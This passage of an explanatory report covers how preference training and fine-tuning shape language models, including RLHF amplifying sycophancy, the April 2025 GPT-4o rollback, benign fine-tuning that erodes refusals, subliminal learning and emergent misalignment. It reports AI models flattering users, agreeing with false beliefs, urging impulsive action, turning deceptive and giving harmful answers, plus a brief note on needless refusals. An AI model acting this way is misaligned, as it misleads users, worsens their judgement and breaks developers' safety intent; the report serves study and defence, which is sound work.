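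Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if both have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the annotators' choices, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers. The labels therefore contain a slight preference for agreement, other things being equal, rather than a general preference for flattery. This estimate depends on how well GPT-4 judged truthfulness. If it made the same mistake as a user, it would have marked the agreeing answer as the truthful one.

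In a second test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive endorsement of each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

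Training on these preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement more common. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score, so

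odds of agreement after training = odds before × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

Agreement grows if the ratio of the two averages is above one, which happens when agreement is correlated with high reward among the answers the starting model already gives. It shrinks if the ratio is below one. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, moderate training has little agreement to amplify.

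Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the model agrees 54% of the time after training.

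Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every agreeing answer closes the gap and brings the rate back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest sufficient correction. Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. The general formula for the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(ratio of the two averages), or zero if the ratio is below one

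The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 30% remains. A penalty of 1 would cut agreement to about 14% but also move the policy further from the one that ordinary training produces.

Answers that agree with the user don't all get the same score, and this can hide the problem until training pushes strongly towards high-scoring answers. Suppose answers that correct the user score 0. Nine in ten answers that agree score −0.5, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. The average agreeing answer scores −0.25, so the reward model seems to score correction higher.

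| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 36% |
| 2 | 5.79 | 71% |

A developer who tested the model early in this run would find slightly less sycophancy than before, but by the end of the run the model would mostly give charming answers.

### Which comparisons create the bias

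Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. These pairs show whether annotators prefer agreement to correction, whereas a pair of agreeing answers shows only which of the two they prefer. For each mixed pair, the researchers calculate ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, and then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators accurately, gentle optimisation increases agreement when this average is positive.

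The average can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1, so gentle training would slightly reduce agreement. An auditor who only counted wins would predict an increase, because the agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons.

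Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public datasets for a bias toward agreeing with the user. An AI grader judged how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. For two kinds of claim, the last two columns below show how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

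| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annotators | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets, close to the 62% in the example above. Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study differences in values, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own questions, strongly preferred the more agreeable answer in such cases.

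Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model may learn from harmless labels that agreement is good in general. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will properly prefer responses that agree with them. A developer could reduce this risk by adding mixed pairs about false beliefs, in which the preferred response corrects the user.

### Testing reward models directly

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

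The researchers next had a second model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that training increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, since the overall result depends on the mix of prompts.

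The 30% to 40% figure comes mostly from quiz questions with an inserted mistake, and the model was told what kind of answers to write, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. The theory is also idealised, since it assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern and training that reaches the exact solution. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy.

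### How much comes from preference training

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, the largest rise on opinion questions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during training on verifiable rewards.

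These results weaken the common claim that annotators' preferences are the main cause, at least in small models. Preference training could still be an indirect cause, because larger models wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models had been through preference training. The small models could have copied a habit that the larger models learned from their own annotators' preferences.

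Part of the dispute is about what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. One is giving weight to a claim in the prompt. Every pretrained model did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a source described as unreliable. The other is abandoning an answer when the user simply objects. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned them more often. The further training used both example answers and preference labels, so the finding does not show how much each contributes.

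A developer who cleans up the preference labels should therefore still expect some sycophancy. The agreement penalty has the same limitation, because it is designed only to return the model to its starting level.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For the next update, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

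Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch.

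OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

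The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, as did the new reward signal. If people enjoy agreement too much, a model that agrees more will score higher on both. An independent measure, such as how often the model corrected a user's false belief, could have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, in combination, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably added to the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much user feedback contributed.

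A simple calculation shows that the explanation is at least plausible. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.4 points above agreement, while the signal from clicks scores agreement 1 point above correction. Correction leads by 0.12 points if the clicks have 20% of the weight, but agreement leads by 0.16 if they have 40%. At β = 10, a model that initially agreed with a false belief 30% of the time would agree 11% of the time after training in the first case and 68% in the second. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but a small change in the balance between two signals can reverse the result.

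After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and explain the known limitations of each update. It planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. These commitments address what went wrong in April, though OpenAI still decided what was serious enough to stop a launch.

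User ratings are still useful because they cost little to collect and come from people with real needs. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could use negative ratings to find conversations for trained annotators to examine, instead of rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. This would keep much of the information in the ratings while weakening the incentive to please users.

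### What sycophantic advice does to people

People may rate an answer highly even when it worsens their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

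The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

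| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a single conversation was enough to produce it. In their letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on these judgements.

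Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A company that trains a model on such ratings, or chooses between models by how often people come back, would tend to end up with one that gives worse advice.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery. The participants were all in the United States, and the study measured their intentions shortly afterwards, not whether they made up with anyone. It also did not cover people who confide in a chatbot every day for months, for whom the effects could be stronger or wear off.

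### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, on 3,298 messages in which a user makes a false, disputed or unverifiable claim. The models agreed when they should have challenged the user in 0.18% to 47.88% of answers, with Claude models having among the lowest rates. Current training methods therefore do not always produce high sycophancy. However, none of the messages contained a plainly valid claim, so a model that challenged everything would have got a perfect score.

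Agreement also depended on the information the model had about the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models wrongly agreed 34% of the time on average when users signalled that they did not want disagreement, and 14% when users seemed open to it. The users were invented, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such information, not how often real people receive such answers.

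Sycophancy rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists published rates from about 58% to more than 90%, but some studies count changed answers and others count agreement with political opinions. As its title indicates, results can also depend on whether researchers use a model's chat interface or connect to it through software. A company that tests only one could miss a problem in the other.

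### Separating prompt writers from annotators

An annotator may prefer an answer that agrees with the user out of sympathy, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared false beliefs matter most when the same person writes a prompt and labels the answers. They predict that such labels produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators, but they have not tested this. Anthropic's annotators labelled answers to their own prompts in 2022, and chatbot users do the same when they click thumbs-up.

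If the conjecture is right, having different people write and label the prompts would help most with uncommon false beliefs. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If prompt writers who hold the belief label their own prompts, they choose agreement 90% of the time. If independent annotators label the prompts instead and one in ten shares the belief, the rate falls to 45%, and the reward model learns to favour correction. If one in three shares it, the rate is 57%, and the reward model still learns to favour agreement.

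Having someone other than the user rate responses does not stop annotators from sympathizing with the user or give them knowledge they lack. The crowd workers in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues had not written the prompts, yet they sometimes preferred a persuasive response that endorsed the user's mistake to one that corrected it. When the conversations are real, this approach also means letting strangers read them, as contractors do in OpenAI's Project Lily.

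A developer could test the conjecture cheaply by having the author of each prompt and an independent annotator label the same pair of answers, then comparing how often each prefers the answer that agrees with the author. The test should include prompts in which the author is wrong. Having different people write the prompts and label the answers also makes sabotage harder, so it is probably worth doing even before the result is known.

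### Penalising agreement

To apply the penalty, the developer needs software that detects when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. Both are difficult to detect because users often imply a belief instead of stating it, and an answer can endorse a mistake by failing to mention it.

If the software treats a true belief as false, the penalty discourages the model from confirming it. For example, if the starting model confirms a true belief 70% of the time and the reward is 1 point higher for confirming it, ordinary training at β = 2 raises the rate to about 95%. With a misplaced penalty of 0.5, the rate reaches only 86%.

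Agreement that the software misses can do more damage, because training will increase it. Suppose the earlier model, which agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agrees openly in 20% of its answers and only by implication in 10%. If the software detects only open agreement, training with the penalty at β = 2 reduces open agreement from 20% to 17% but raises implied agreement from 10% to 23%. The developer measures an improvement, but total agreement has grown from 30% to 40%.

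The penalty therefore needs a separate check, ideally by people who read a sample of answers without using the software's verdicts. With that check, the penalty is a promising control because it targets the bias and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method, inserting a request from the user for truthful answers before the reward model scored a conversation. This takes almost no effort and requires no new labels. It made the reward model's choices less sycophantic, though they remained far worse than those of a judge who always preferred the truth.

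### Guidelines against flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out, but users clicking thumbs-up don't consult a rulebook.

A rule such as "don't reward flattery" is probably too vague for trained annotators. Useful guidelines would distinguish acknowledging a feeling from endorsing a claim. For example, a model can sympathize with someone who is angry with a friend without declaring the friend at fault. The guidelines should also include examples in which the user is right. Otherwise annotators may reward contradiction for its own sake, much as earlier safety labels led models to refuse harmless requests.

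AI judges need equally careful instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. In the rubric for social harmony, Claude Opus instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rubrics that played each quality down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference had been 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had picked qualities likely to cause trouble, and 20 chosen at random had effects in both directions. Even so, a developer should test any rubric for warmth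 or support on pairs of responses in which one kindly corrects the user and the other kindly agrees. Replacing annotators with an AI judge does not remove the bias if the rubric rewards it.

### Tests that can stop a release

A sycophancy test should present the same question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with a mistaken one. It should also challenge the model after both right and wrong answers. A good model changes its answer when the user has a point and otherwise keeps it, so measuring only how often it gives way would reward stubbornness.

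The results for the 14 models suggest that these prompts should be run both with and without a user profile, and that the tests should include users who clearly don't want to hear that they are wrong. The April 2025 update included changes to memory, so a test on an empty conversation could have missed part of the problem.

The test has to be large enough to detect a modest change. If wrongful agreement rises from 5% to 8% between two versions, 100 prompts per version would probably not be enough to distinguish the rise from chance, but 1,000 probably would. The developer should also set the limit on wrongful agreement before seeing the results. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give its testers' doubts when the launch was ready and the other results looked good.

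Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of this kind before release, because companies gain little from reducing a behaviour that users enjoy. A limit set by regulators would remove some of that commercial pressure. It would be easiest to set for factual mistakes, where most people can agree on the right answer. For advice about a quarrel, someone would have to decide whose judgement the model should match, and Reddit votes are a weak basis for a legal standard.

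## Fine-tuning a model that someone else has trained

A developer's release tests don't cover the versions that customers later make from its model. A company that wants its own chatbot usually starts with another developer's foundation model and fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset. A garden centre, for example, might fine-tune one on its staff's answers to customers. The resulting model still reflects the choices of annotators whom the garden centre never hired, who worked under guidelines it may never have seen. Those choices can reach the fine-tuned model through the foundation model's weights, public preference data, or answers that another model wrote.

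### What the weights carry

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, declines to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1,600 examples of school mathematics, and it still declined. Those examples had nothing to do with robbery, so the fine-tuned model inherited the refusal from the original weights. A fine-tuned model can also inherit flattery and needless refusals this way.

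Weights also carry values into new reward models, because developers normally build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever, in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Over 27 such prompts, the Llama group scored words about individual achievement relatively highly, and the Gemma group words about relationships. The pattern was reversed on another 27 prompts, for things like the worst thing ever.

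The difference already existed in the pretrained models. To test whether preference labels could remove it, the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then held steady. Bringing the two families close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, so the effect on longer answers, such as a page of advice, is less certain.

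A company that builds both its policy and its reward model on the same foundation model can inherit a bias twice, because the ideal solution combines the starting policy with the reward model's score. If the starting model answers "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.2 higher, then training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of "Freedom" by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, and raises its share from 67% to 84%.

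### Public preference data

Anthropic published the comparisons its annotators made in 2022, and developers still train on them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson et al., 2026) audited all 160,800 training pairs. For each pair, it measured how showing a language model similar pairs changed the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked a sample of the oddest results, each alongside a contrasting pair, for whether either label was reversed. It confirmed errors 2.2 times as often as in a random sample.

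Reversing or removing the flagged labels before direct preference optimisation raised the trained model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.5 to 0.6 points on the uncorrected test, but by 3.1 to 3.5 points on test pairs whose labels the researchers had corrected. A buyer comparing two models on the uncorrected test could therefore give a lower score to the one that better predicts the corrected preferences.

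The same team examined HelpSteer2, another public dataset, in which annotators graded answers one at a time. Some answers with top marks contained invented citations or wrong dates. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 suspicious pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs chosen at random. Song and colleagues think the annotators may have overlooked errors because they were fluent and well formatted, which would fit the earlier finding that crowd workers miss mistakes in confident answers.

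The number of wrong labels in public datasets is harder to estimate. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored four public datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the labels in Anthropic's data, reversed the 25% that conflicted with its predictions, and got a better policy from the altered set than from the original. But a conflicting label can also come from an annotator with a minority view rather than from an error.

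It can also be hard to find out who made the choices in a preference dataset. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 labelled two widely used collections, UltraFeedback and Nectar. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that Skywork, a set of 77,000 comparisons, is a selection from other public data. A company that downloads a reward model trained on such a selection is several steps away from the annotators, and any sabotage of the original data can reach the company through those same steps.

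### Answers from another model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers. The student picks up habits visible in the teacher's answers, such as flattery, and can also pick up traits that no reader would find there.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised and published in *Nature* in 2026. The researcher tells a teacher model that it loves owls, has it continue sequences of numbers, filters out anything that refers to owls, and trains a student model on the rest. The researcher then trains a second student on numbers from a teacher that was not given this instruction. If only the first student then prefers owls, the numbers must have transmitted the preference.

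According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits pass from teacher to student mainly when the two share a starting model, and the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that imitates the teacher's. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

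Researchers gave the teacher models these traits through prompts or fine-tuning. A bias that a teacher learned from its annotators might not spread in the same way, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't. A company can't rule out such traits by reading the model-written answers, so it has to test the student model trained on them.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that a company wanted to keep. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two chatbots on ordinary public datasets, using one pass through the data. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about images. GPT-4 then judged the chatbots' answers to 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit. The table gives the share of answers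 that received the worst possible harm score.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The damage was consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests.

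Later open models have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each version on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least ten percentage points. Most runs used LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the share rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B in the runs that weakened it, and from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% for Qwen3-32B. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA in both models where the team tried it.

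The kind of data mattered a great deal. Among the seven main models, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, while medical exam questions never did and school mathematics did in only one model. Narrow tasks are still not guaranteed to be safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same mathematics dataset that left it nearly unharmed in Cao and colleagues' runs, so the training settings probably matter too. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed the result by up to 26 points.

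A company may also miss the damage if it tests the model in the wrong language. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model of 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards. The English rate showed no detectable change. The Korean rate rose similarly even when the training data contained no Korean.

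Three native Korean speakers who did not know which model had written each answer confirmed the rise, but found it only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier did. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless prompts, so it was apparently reacting partly to a change in style.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to the opening words of an answer. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made it begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how text that opens with an apology usually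 continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words.

Preference training does little to change a model's answers to harmful requests beyond their opening words. The reward model scores answers that the policy itself writes, and once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces an answer that starts badly and then recovers. Annotators don't write such answers either, so nothing teaches the model to stop halfway. Fine-tuning on thousands of cheerful, direct answers changes how the model begins, and it then continues the answer as it began.

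Cao and colleagues' results fit this account and add to it. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the original models, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last marker before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. The information that a request was harmful had survived, but it no longer led so reliably to a refusal. (A probe detects what information is present, which is not proof that the model uses it.)

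If so, the upstream developer could make refusals harder to break. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it harder to trick. Separately, they limited how far fine-tuning could shift the first few words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. A customer who has only the finished weights can't easily tell whether the developer did any of this.

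### When narrow bad data spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with undisclosed security holes and found that it also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. When asked for a way to make money quickly, for instance, it suggested violence. They called this effect emergent misalignment. The most quoted figure, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, overstates the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this rate came from eight questions picked for their interesting results, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

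Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 code examples, comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again got worse, by 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, got worse in both of their runs, and they were among the largest. The models usually learned the coding task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misbehavior and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

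Code is only one trigger, and a fairly weak one in smaller models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, including wrong financial advice. From a set of 3,202 test items, they left out those on the subject of each model's training. They measured each bad behaviour as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

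A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers has a shift of 0.5, half of the possible increase. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

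The two newest models changed least, but it is too early to conclude that newer models are resistant. Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, LoRA reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why it changed less. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination once and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found one for fine-tuning on insecure code.

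All of these models learned from example answers, not preference labels, and the researchers made the examples bad on purpose. A garden centre whose data contains scattered mistakes would probably see a much smaller effect. But if one careless employee wrote all the answers about pesticides, the dataset would start to resemble those in the experiments.

### Small datasets magnify each annotator's errors

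A company that collects its own preference labels has more control over them, but each annotator has more influence. Suppose five employees of the garden centre label 500 comparisons in equal shares. Four of them pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the fifth always picks the answer that recommends buying something, which is the worse one in every comparison. The better answer then wins 64% of comparisons instead of 80%, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.58. In a pool of 40 annotators, the same person would have lowered the gap only to 1.27.

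One annotator can distort the labels on a single subject even more. If the fifth employee labels 15 of the 20 comparisons about fertiliser and gets them all wrong, and the others get four of the remaining five right, the better answer wins only 20% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the worse one higher. This can also happen by chance when every annotator is careful. If annotators choose the better of two answers 60% of the time on average, there is a 13% chance that most of 20 labels will favour the worse one. With 200 labels, the chance is about 0.2%.

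A small dataset can add its own faults to a model without removing the inherited ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference data often exceeds 20%, which would mean over 100 bad labels in a set of 500. Methods that find errors by comparing similar items, like Song and colleagues' audit, have few comparisons to make when each question appears only once. A few hundred labels are also far too few to override values that persisted through tens of thousands of labels in Christian and colleagues' experiments.

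Its size does make one thing affordable. At five minutes each, a second person could relabel all 500 comparisons in about 42 hours.

### Checking before and after

The first step is to read the documentation of any public dataset, reward model or foundation model to find out who chose the preferred answers, when, under which instructions, and where the answers came from. If the company can't tell from the documentation whether people or a model supplied the labels, it should assume it will have to find faults by testing.

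The company can next check the labels. For a large public dataset, it can have staff relabel a few hundred random comparisons without seeing the original labels, and more from its own line of business, because a dataset that is sound on average may still be poor on a particular topic, such as plant diseases.

The company should then run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning, with the system prompt it will use in practice. The tests should include at least harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and questions in which the user holds a mistaken belief. The harmless requests help reveal whether a model looks safer only because it refuses more. The tests should also include some open questions far from the company's business, since emergent misalignment appears there. A short list of questions can miss it. Averaged over the eight models in Domingues and colleagues'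 study, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 test requests could still have a true harmful-answer rate of about 1%. The tests should cover every language that customers use, and people should read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, because a classifier can mistake a new style for harm. Because results vary so much between random seeds, the company has to test the exact version it plans to release.

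Mixing safety examples into the training data helps only partly. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the Alpaca dataset when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of harmful responses fell from 31.8% without the refusals to 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The last figure is still about four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues used 47 of the model's own refusals, copied five times. This reduced the rise in harmful responses in Korean more than a method that adjusts each training step to protect safety, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

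Finally, the company should keep the original model and save copies during training, so that it can return to an earlier version if the latest one is faulty. If it used LoRA, it can remove the added weights instead. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company should find out how long the old version will remain available. Retraining on corrected data is less certain to fix the problem than returning to an earlier version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common remedies reduced misbehaviour, but some of it remained and appeared only in response to particular prompts.

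### What the upstream developer would have to disclose

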